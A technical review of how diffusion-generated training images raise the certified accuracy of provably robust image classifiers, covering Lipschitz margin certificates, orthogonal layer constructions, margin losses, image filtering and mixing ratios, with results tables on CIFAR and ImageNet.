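# Generated training data for certified and provably robust image classifiers

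## Robustness certificates and generated images

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. A certified classifier also comes with a proof, computed for each picture, that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. Since about 2023, researchers have trained certified classifiers on a mixture of real images and images generated by a diffusion model, which works by removing noise step by step. This report covers how much the mixture raises the share of images for which a proof succeeds, and whether a shortage of data had limited the performance of certified classifiers.

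### Adversarial examples and testing by attack

Robustness proofs are needed because tiny changes to an image can make an ordinary classifier mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would alter each one's predicted class. They succeeded for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, with changes that a viewer can hardly see. In one set of photographs, every altered version was classified as "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes less than a tenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled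 a second network trained on entirely different images, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

Many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a score that is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every input value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n. Even when ε is too small for the eye to notice, this total can be large because n is large (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels). Neural networks are not weighted sums, but they behave enough like them that a single step of this kind, along the sign of the gradient, reliably makes them misclassify images. Goodfellow and colleagues then added such examples to the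 training set, an early form of adversarial training. On handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Many other defences followed, and most were reported as robust because their designers had attacked the network and failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences from a single conference. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient, for instance through a step that has no derivative or through randomness at test time. Adversarial examples still existed for these networks, but the standard attack could not find them. Athalye and colleagues used substitutes for the missing gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obscuring gradients, and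 their attacks did not contradict its published results. By 2020 designers knew that they had to tailor attacks to their own defence, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried to do so.

A network is robust to an attack only if no change available to the attacker causes an error, and no finite list of failed attacks can prove that. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robustness, and a better attack can lower the measured figure.

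### What a certificate adds

A certificate gives a lower bound on the same quantity. For a given image, it provides a certified radius, a distance within which it is proven that no attack can change the prediction. The two common measures of distance are ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the change across all pixel values, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel value.

The standard metric is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof covers a stated radius. (Some papers call it certified robust accuracy, CRA, or verified robust accuracy, VRA.) At radius zero it equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. At any larger radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. An image that fails certification may still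 be safe, because the proof may cover a smaller radius than the one within which the classification actually holds.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field, that a model can be confidently wrong about an input and still receive a valid certificate, which then guarantees the same wrong prediction throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy does not count such images as successes, because the test set is labelled. In use there are no labels, so a user learns from a certificate only that nearby images would have led to the same prediction.

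### The margin certificate

For one large class of networks the certificate follows from a few lines of algebra. Write F(x) for the list of scores that the network assigns to image x. The network has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ for every image x and every change δ,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Let M be the margin, the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up. To change the prediction, an attacker has to lift some rival class above the top class, and so has to close a gap of at least M.

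Suppose a change δ lowers the top score by a and raises the rival's score by b. The gap shrinks by a + b. Both a and b are components of the same change in the score list, whose total length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit the sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, each at L‖δ‖/√2, which gives a sum of √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore safe as long as √2·L‖δ‖ stays below M, and the certified radius is

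radius = M / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, stated the certificate in this form and proved it. The √2 is a small saving. A cruder argument would let each of the two scores move by the full L‖δ‖ and would put a 2 in its place, but a change that spends everything on lowering one score has nothing left for raising the other. (When the ℓ∞ distance measures both the image change and the score change, there is no such shared budget, and the factor is indeed 2.)

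The most common ℓ2 radius in the field is 36/255 ≈ 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If a 1-Lipschitz network (L = 1) classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25/1.414 ≈ 0.177. This exceeds 0.141, so the image counts towards certified accuracy. A correctly classified image with a margin of 0.15 has a certified radius of about 0.106 and does not count. At this radius, an image needs a margin of about 0.20 to count.

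The formula also shows that a large margin alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it does the same to L, so the radii don't change. The radius depends on the margin relative to L, and nobody knows L exactly for an ordinary network. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L, but this bound is usually far too large. For a network without any special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times too large, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After training that rewarded large margins relative to L, the bound was within a factor of about 1.4 of their estimate, and the median radius was 1.02. The certificate itself takes little computation, and nearly all the work is in training a network that has large certified radii.

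Certified classifiers fall into three families. Lipschitz-constrained networks keep each layer's Lipschitz constant small, usually at 1, so that the margin from a single run of the network gives the certificate. Networks trained with interval bounds pass a range of possible values through the layers, and the proof succeeds if the correct class scores highest everywhere in the final range. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the vote to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability, whereas the other two families give deterministic certificates, which hold with certainty.

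### Datasets and radii

Nearly all the experiments use four public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes such as frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes of 500 each. ImageNet, the standard large dataset, has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with smaller images.

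Papers on Lipschitz-constrained networks usually report results at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on the three smaller datasets. The table gives the margin a 1-Lipschitz network needs at each radius, and the CIFAR-10 results from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) for a network of 256 million parameters trained without generated images.

| ℓ2 radius | As a decimal | Margin needed at L = 1 | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
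|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 0 | above 0 | 85.0% |
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 73.2% |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 58.8% |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy is lower on harder datasets. At 36/255, the same design reached 44.1% on CIFAR-100 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, and a version with two billion parameters reached 41.2% on ImageNet. Work on randomized smoothing commonly uses a much larger ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% at that radius.

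The usual ℓ∞ radius on the CIFAR datasets is 8/255, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, moves each value by about two thirds of one step. Moving every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly twelve times as much. Certified accuracies therefore cannot be compared directly across the two measures, or across different radii under the same measure.

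### Diffusion models as a source of training images

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover real images from copies with random noise added. Training covers many images and all noise strengths, from a light grain to noise that hides the picture. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise, estimates the clean image behind it, moves a small way towards that estimate, removing a little of the noise, and repeats. The final image resembles the training images but need not be a copy of any of them. The models in this literature are the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), its improved version IDDPM, and the elucidating diffusion model (EDM) of 2022, which produces better images in about 20 steps.

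Generated training images can be labelled in two ways. One is to generate images without regard to class and then label them with an ordinary, non-robust classifier. The other is to give the diffusion model the class of each image during its training. One can then request an image of a particular class, such as a frog, and use that class as the label. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which applied EDM images to Lipschitz-constrained networks, describes the second method for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With either method, the label is assumed to be correct, since no person has looked at the image.

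Generated images have improved adversarial training, even though in most of this work the diffusion model learns only from the classifier's own training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added DDPM images and raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and without outside data, from 57.14% to 66.10%. This was slightly higher than the 65.87% an earlier network had reached with additional real images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same training procedure, replaced the DDPM images with EDM images, and reached 70.69%. At an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, they reached 84.86%.

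Certified accuracy had more room to grow, since at the same ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 the best deterministic certificates then covered only about 40% of test images. It was unclear whether generated images would help. According to Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz-constrained networks often fail to fit even the training set of CIFAR-100, a problem that more images are unlikely to fix. But they also found that when they enlarged their own network further, its clean accuracy kept rising while its certified accuracy fell, which they attributed to the small size of the dataset. If that explanation is right, more images should help. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) asked whether the recipe that worked for adversarial training also works for networks with robustness proofs, and whether certified accuracy keeps rising with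 the number of generated images.

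## Generating, filtering and mixing the images

Researchers train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training set, use it to generate images class by class, sometimes discard those whose labels look doubtful, and fill every training batch with real and generated images in a fixed proportion. When Altstidl and colleagues began their study, they knew of only one earlier use of generated images in training for deterministic certificates, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). In that paper, Kai Hu and collaborators generated one million images for each dataset with IDDPM, did not filter them, and used equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch.

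Largely the same group then varied the generator, the filter and the proportion of generated images in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. The table gives the certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for one Lipschitz-constrained network trained in eight ways.

| Generator | Lowest-scored 20% discarded | Real : generated in a batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
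| IDDPM | no | 1 : 1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM | yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| EDM | no | 1 : 1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| EDM | yes | generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Most of the gain came from the simplest mixture. Mixing unfiltered IDDPM images with real images in equal numbers raised certified accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points on CIFAR-100. The better generator, the filter and the higher proportion of generated images together added another 2.5 and 3.6 points, respectively.

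### Training the generator

The diffusion model is trained only on the classifier's training set so that the comparison with ordinary training is fair. This way, the generated images cannot leak information about the test images, and any gain comes from better use of the same data. Also, many problems have no suitable outside dataset.

A result from adversarial training suggests how much outside data can contribute. Wang and colleagues trained the same classifier design on Tiny-ImageNet twice, each time with a million generated images. The classifier reached 23.40% accuracy under attack when the EDM had learned only from Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images, and 31.30% when the EDM had learned from all of ImageNet. The share of real images also differed between the runs (40% and 20%), but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly eight points.

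Researchers compare generators by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They pass a set of real images and a set of generated images, usually 50,000, through a standard image-recognition network and record its internal features for each image. They then summarize each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features, and compute

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½),

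where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average features differ, and the second when the features vary or correlate differently in the two sets. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. On CIFAR-10, IDDPM has an FID of 3.27 and EDM an FID of 1.79.

Replacing IDDPM with EDM raised certified accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. These differences are small, and Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or a minor change of settings can move certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. But EDM did better in all four comparisons, with and without the filter on both datasets, which suggests that the effect is real.

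For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues compared a wider range of image quality. They generated CIFAR-10 images with the same EDM but varied the number of denoising steps from 5 to 40, and trained a classifier on a million images from each setting. Without generated images, the classifier's best accuracy under attack was 54.37%.

| Denoising steps | FID | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
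| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% |

The five-step images had an FID about twenty times as high as the best, but they still improved results by more than three points. Going from 5 to 10 steps added another five points. Further steps brought slight improvements, which were probably not just noise, since five runs of the 20-step setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. IDDPM and EDM both already have low FIDs, so the modest difference between them in certified training fits this pattern.

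FID has two limitations as a measure of generated training data. It compares whole sets of images, so a generator that reproduced the training set would get the best possible score, zero, while adding nothing. It also ignores labels, so it does not penalize an excellent picture of a truck labelled "frog", which would harm training.

In all of this work the classifier learns from the finished images and does not use the diffusion model's internal features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its own features with the diffusion model's during adversarial training, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

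### Sampling by class

Researchers generate class-conditional images by specifying a class, so each image comes with a label, and they can generate equal numbers for every class. When an ordinary classifier labels the images instead, its mistakes enter the training data. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used for labeling was correct on 96.15% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 80.47% of CIFAR-100 test images. If it were no more accurate on generated images, about one in five CIFAR-100 labels would be wrong.

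They compared class-conditional sampling with sampling without a class on CIFAR-10, again in adversarial training. With 20 denoising steps, class-conditional images led to 91.12% clean accuracy and 63.35% under attack, against 89.76% and 62.45% for images sampled without a class. Image quality, as measured by FID, cannot fully explain this difference. The class-conditional images had a slightly better FID (1.82 against 1.96), but class-conditional images made in only 10 steps had a worse FID of 2.48 and still led to 90.96% and 62.81%. More reliable labels are a plausible part of the explanation.

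### Discarding doubtful images

Asking for a frog does not guarantee a frog. Some generated images look more like another class, and others are too malformed to belong to any. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* deals with these by means of a separate classifier, which needs no robustness of its own because it only sorts the training data. The group took a large network that others had trained on 940 million images, kept its features fixed, and fitted a new final layer to each dataset. This classifier was right on 94% of CIFAR-10 test images, 86% of CIFAR-100 images and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet images. For every generated image they recorded the probability that it assigned to the requested class, and they dropped the fifth of the images with the lowest probabilities. (The 940 million images are outside data, which complicates the comparison with networks that use none.)

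At equal proportions, the filter added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, about three times as much. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* attributes the difference to wrong labels, on the grounds that a larger proportion of generated images fail to match the requested class when there are more classes. This is plausible because CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple and oak trees, which look much alike at 32 by 32 pixels, and the diffusion model has only 500 examples of each to learn from. However, the evidence is indirect, since it is based on the size of the filter's effect rather than a count of wrong labels.

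A wrong label is also likely to do more damage in certified training than in ordinary training. An ordinary network can memorize one maple mislabelled as an oak without changing its predictions for similar images. Certified training pushes the network to score "oak" above every other class throughout a ball around that image, and a network with a small Lipschitz constant can only change its scores gradually. Fitting the wrong label therefore reduces the network's margin on nearby maples.

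A low score does not show whether an image is mislabelled or is correctly labelled but hard to recognize. The classifier errs on about one in seven CIFAR-100 test images, so it must also give low scores to some good images. Other groups have selected images differently. To get a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the top-scoring 20% of each class, but they used every image when they wanted more than a million. Altstidl and colleagues picked a million images from the same five million without regard to score. They wanted to avoid bias from the selecting classifier, and they were comparing pools of different sizes, so filtering only the smaller pools would have made the comparison misleading.

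### Choosing the proportion

In the Carnegie Mellon ablation, certified accuracy rose with the number of generated images per real image, up to the highest ratio in the table. Going from one to three generated images per real image added 1.6 points on both datasets, more than the filter or the change of generator added on either.

Part of this gain may come from the larger batches. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, each batch held 256 real and 256 generated images. The 1:3 setting kept the 256 real images but used 768 generated ones, which doubled the number of images processed at every training step from 512 to 1,024. It is therefore not possible to say how much of the 1.6 points is due to the proportion of generated images and how much to the larger batches.

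Altstidl and colleagues separated the two by holding the total fixed. Each epoch, normally one pass through the training set, consisted of 50,000 images, the size of the original set, so each generated image replaced a real one. They varied the generated share from 0 to 100% on one network with ℓ∞ certificates and one with ℓ2 certificates. Clean accuracy stopped improving at about 60% generated images and certified accuracy at about 70%. They used 70% in their other experiments, which is close to the 75% of the 1:3 setting. Fixing the total also means that an epoch takes as long with generated images as without them.

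Both groups found that training on generated images alone gave higher certified accuracy than training on real images alone. In the Carnegie Mellon ablation, the advantage was 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100.

They differ more on what happens when all the real images are removed. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack peaks at about 70% generated images and then falls. Wang and colleagues got the best result at 30% real images with a pool of a million, and at 20% real with five million, although the preference for 20% rests on differences of at most 0.2 points. Altstidl and colleagues describe the fall beyond 70% as significant in adversarial training and less pronounced in their own certified networks, and they suggest that it may become possible to train such networks on generated images only. The results in the table above are less encouraging. Removing the real images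 from the 1:3 mixture lowered the result by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, and the network did worse than even the one trained on the filtered 1:1 mixture. The Carnegie Mellon group attributed this to overfitting. Since the real images are already at hand, there is little reason to leave them out.

Real and generated images may also need different augmentation, which means randomly altering training images to add variety. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* applies random cropping and mirroring to all images, but uses RandAugment, a stronger method that combines several random transformations such as rotations and colour changes, only on the real ones. The million generated images already provided enough variety. Results from adversarial training are similar. Wang and colleagues tried five stronger methods on a mixture with a million generated images,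 and none gave higher accuracy under attack than cropping and mirroring.

### Distinct images and draws

A statement that a network "trained on a million generated images" can refer to two different quantities. One is the size of the pool, meaning the number of distinct images that the diffusion model produced. The other is the number of draws, meaning how many times a generated image entered a training batch. If an epoch contains n images, of which a share g are generated, then training for E epochs on a pool of N images uses each generated image

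E × g × n / N

times on average.

Altstidl and colleagues set n to 50,000 and g to 0.7, so each epoch contains 35,000 generated images and 15,000 real ones. Over 600 epochs, that makes 21 million draws of generated images. Each generated image comes up about 21 times with a pool of 1 million, and about twice with a pool of 10 million. The real images account for 9 million draws from 50,000 distinct images, so each comes up 180 times, compared with 600 times without generated images.

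The same calculation gives very different rates of repetition for other CIFAR-10 runs. For the two Carnegie Mellon papers, it assumes that an epoch is one pass through the real images.

| Training run | Epochs | Generated pool | Generated draws | Draws per generated image | Draws per real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altstidl and colleagues, with a pool of 1 million | 600 | 1 million | 21 million | 21 | 180 |
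| *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* | 800 | 1 million | 40 million | 40 | 800 |
| *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, 1:3 | 800 | 1 million | 120 million | 120 | 800 |
| Wang and colleagues, largest run | 2,000 | 50 million | 80 million | 1.6 | 400 |

The third row's pool of one million images is inferred from the appendix to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which refers to the earlier paper for how the images were made. If the filter removed a fifth of them, 800,000 remained and the network saw each about 150 times. The group generated two million images for ImageNet, which is fewer than two per real photograph, compared with twenty per real photograph for CIFAR-10's one million.

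A large pool does not help if training is too short to use it. In one series of experiments, Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with 35,000 generated images in each, or 14 million draws in total. Their pool held 50 million images, so at least 36 million never reached the classifier. If each draw is random and independent, the classifier is expected to see a share of 1 − e^(−draws/pool size) of the pool at least once, which here is about 24%, or 12 million images. At a fixed number of epochs, enlarging the pool only replaces repeated images with new ones, so it changes little once repeats are rare.

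Over 600 epochs of 50,000 images each, a network trained only on real images sees each one 600 times, while a network trained only on a pool of a million generated images sees each one about 30 times. Training on the generated set works better, but that set has twenty times as many distinct images, so the result does not show that one generated image is as useful for training as one real image.

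## Lipschitz-constrained networks: training and measured gains

Several groups have each trained the same Lipschitz-constrained network with and without generated images. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy on the CIFAR datasets rose by about 2 to 5 points when generated images replaced some of the real ones, and by 6 to 11 points when they were added to the real ones. On ImageNet, it rose by about 3 points. All of these networks need a way to keep the Lipschitz constant small and a loss function that rewards large margins.

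### Controlling the Lipschitz constant

Each layer of a network typically multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function, the activation. The Lipschitz constant of the matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any input, known as the spectral norm. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, so a network whose layers all have a constant of at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz.

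Multiplying the layers' constants can overstate L because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together the layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid this problem. They preserve the length of every vector, so a chain of them has a constant of exactly 1. The activation should also preserve length as far as possible, so most of these networks replace the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with MinMax, which outputs each pair of values with the larger first.

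One way to control the Lipschitz constant is to add it to the training objective. GloRo (from "globally robust") estimates each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ and rescales it until it points in the direction that W stretches most. The product of the estimates gives L for the whole network, and the loss penalizes L when it is large relative to the margins. The weights remain unconstrained. The method takes little compute for convolutions, but large dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, take longer to become nearly orthogonal. With the same generated images, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* compared eight dense layers under the GloRo penalty with eight orthogonal ones. The orthogonal layers raised certified accuracy from 77.0% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100.

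Power iteration can also make the certified radius too large, because it approaches the spectral norm from below and stopping early gives too small an L. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who formally verified a certifier of this kind found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. A method that approaches the norm from above would remove the risk of underestimating L.

The second approach makes every weight matrix orthogonal by construction. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and a fixed formula turns V into the orthogonal matrix W that the layer applies.

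| Method | Formula for W | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = V − Vᵀ | Matrix inverse |
| LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | Inverse square root, by repeated approximation |
| Cholesky | C⁻¹V, where C is lower triangular and CCᵀ = VVᵀ | Triangular system of equations |
| BRO (block reflector orthogonal) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Inverse of a smaller matrix |

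The choice of formula affects speed as well as accuracy. In the dense-layer comparison, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32.4 seconds with Cholesky layers and 37.8 seconds with Cayley layers.

### The block reflector construction

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced the BRO formula to certified training. Take a matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m and the columns are linearly independent, and define

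P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ and W = I − 2P.

The matrix P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so it keeps the part of the vector inside that space and removes the rest. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once:

P² = V(VᵀV)⁻¹(VᵀV)(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = P.

Both P and W are symmetric, which gives

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

W is therefore orthogonal whatever values training gives to V. It is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in V's column space and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W has zeros on its diagonal and −1 in the other two positions. It sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3), and both have length 5.

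V needs fewer columns than rows. If it were square, its columns would span the whole space and W would equal −I for every V, leaving nothing to learn. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from these layers, sets n to half of m in its larger CIFAR version. A single layer still cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric and some orthogonal matrices, such as a quarter turn, are not. The network therefore needs many layers, with activations in between, to be flexible.

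Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over the image, and making that grid orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. BRO layers solve this with the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around at the image edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each spatial frequency. The layer pads its input with zeros, transforms both the input and V, builds an orthogonal matrix from V at each frequency, multiplies the transformed input by it, and transforms back. The matrices contain complex numbers, so conjugate transposes replace the ordinary ones, but the final output is real. All of these steps preserve length. The layer then crops the padding, which can shorten a vector slightly but never lengthen it, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz and the certificate remains valid.

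LOT uses the same transform but approximates the inverse square root by Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that this approximation can fail to give an orthogonal matrix when the parameters are badly scaled, even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO does not need the approximation. Many networks combine several methods. BRONet, for example, uses the GloRo-style penalty in its first layer, BRO in its convolutions, and Cholesky in the dense layers of its larger version.

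### Updating orthogonal weights directly

The weight matrices in LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' network, start out orthogonal. The optimizer moves each one along the orthogonal manifold, the set of orthogonal matrices, without using a free matrix V.

An ordinary gradient step would leave this set. The optimizer first removes the part of the gradient G that points away from the manifold at the current matrix X, which leaves

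G − X·(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.

From this it computes a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ (Δᵀ = −Δ) and replaces X by X·exp(Δ). Because Δ is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(Δ) is exp(−Δ), which is also its inverse, so exp(Δ) is orthogonal. The new X is orthogonal because it is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, so Hu and colleagues replace exp(Δ) with the first few terms of its series. When the size of Δ is below 0.05, they use I + Δ + Δ²/2. Multiplying this expression by its transpose gives I + Δ⁴/4, so a single step departs from orthogonality by less than two parts in a million. These errors accumulate, so the optimizer resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch. Without the resets, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

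This approach works for square matrices but has no known equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore moves information across the image by shifting some of its channels by one pixel in each of the four directions. This preserves length because it only rearranges values. The optimizer's updates and the shifts require little enough computation to be practical for networks with billions of parameters. LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and certification.

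### Losses that reward a margin

A certificate at radius ε requires a margin M above √2·L·ε, so the loss has to penalize small margins even when the prediction is correct. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss, which equals the shortfall √2·L·ε − M when the margin is too small and zero otherwise.

GloRo uses a related idea with the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. It adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. This class outscores the top class exactly when the margin is too small for a certificate. Lowering the loss therefore requires a larger margin or a smaller L. EMMA, a refinement of this method, adjusts the scores of the wrong classes for each image separately, so that the loss applies the full radius mainly to the highest-scoring wrong class. LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt use EMMA, often with a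 training radius larger than the one they report. BRONet uses a training radius of 108/255 on the CIFAR datasets, and LipNeXt uses 1.5 times the test radius on ImageNet.

A Lipschitz-constrained network cannot give every image a large margin, because its scores can change only gradually from one image to the next. Lai and colleagues therefore designed the logit annealing loss to stop rewarding margins that are already large. It subtracts an offset of 2 from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature T = 0.75, and converts them to probabilities. If p is the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

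−T·(1 − p)⁵·log p.

Without the factor (1 − p)⁵, this would be a scaled cross-entropy loss. The factor is 1/32 at p = 0.5 and 1/100,000 at p = 0.9, so images with large margins soon have almost no influence. On CIFAR-100, the loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. When Lai and colleagues applied it to LiResNet trained with generated images on CIFAR-10, it made no difference at 36/255 and added 1.1 points at 108/255. These effects are much smaller than those of the generated images.

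### The same networks at a fixed number of images

Altstidl and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison on two ℓ2 designs. One was the LOT network, with 10, 20 or 40 layers (sizes S, M and L). The other, which they call GloroNet, was a LiResNet with the GloRo penalty in four sizes, from XS (6 blocks of 128 channels) to L (18 blocks of 256 channels). They trained every size for one, two and three times a base number of epochs (200 for LOT and 800 for GloroNet). They trained each network once on real images alone and once with each of three pools of 1, 5 and 10 million EDM images. Generated images replaced real ones within each epoch, so they added no computation.

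The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for the smallest and largest networks and the shortest and longest runs.

| Network | Epochs | Real images only | 1 million generated | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-S | 200 | 63.45% | 65.81% | 65.93% | 66.17% |
| LOT-S | 600 | 63.81% | 67.75% | 68.00% | 68.07% |
| LOT-L | 200 | 64.53% | 67.34% | 67.47% | 67.58% |
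| LOT-L | 600 | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet-XS | 800 | 63.44% | 65.29% | 65.57% | 65.17% |
| GloroNet-XS | 2,400 | 64.14% | 66.53% | 66.34% | 66.60% |
| GloroNet-L | 800 | 65.09% | 66.97% | 66.80% | 67.06% |
| GloroNet-L | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |

Generated images helped in all 63 comparisons with the matching network trained on real images, across all sizes, training lengths and pools. The smallest gain was 1.56 points. Altstidl and colleagues were able to run each setting only once, so differences of half a point between neighbouring cells mean little, but gains in all 63 comparisons are very unlikely to be noise.

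Training length affected the size of the gain most. The next table shows the gain from the best of the three pools, measured against the same network trained for the same number of epochs on real images.

| Network | Base epochs | Twice as long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-S | +2.72 | +3.94 | +4.26 |
| LOT-M | +3.57 | +4.24 | +5.03 |
| LOT-L | +3.05 | +4.19 | +4.66 |
| GloroNet-XS | +2.13 | +2.69 | +2.46 |
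| GloroNet-S | +1.90 | +2.10 | +2.28 |
| GloroNet-M | +1.78 | +2.25 | +2.69 |
| GloroNet-L | +1.97 | +2.51 | +2.91 |

For LOT, tripling the training time increased the gain by about 1.5 points at every network size. Going from the smallest to the largest network at a fixed training length increased it by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. GloroNet shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Its larger versions reach higher certified accuracy with or without generated images, so size has little effect on the gain.

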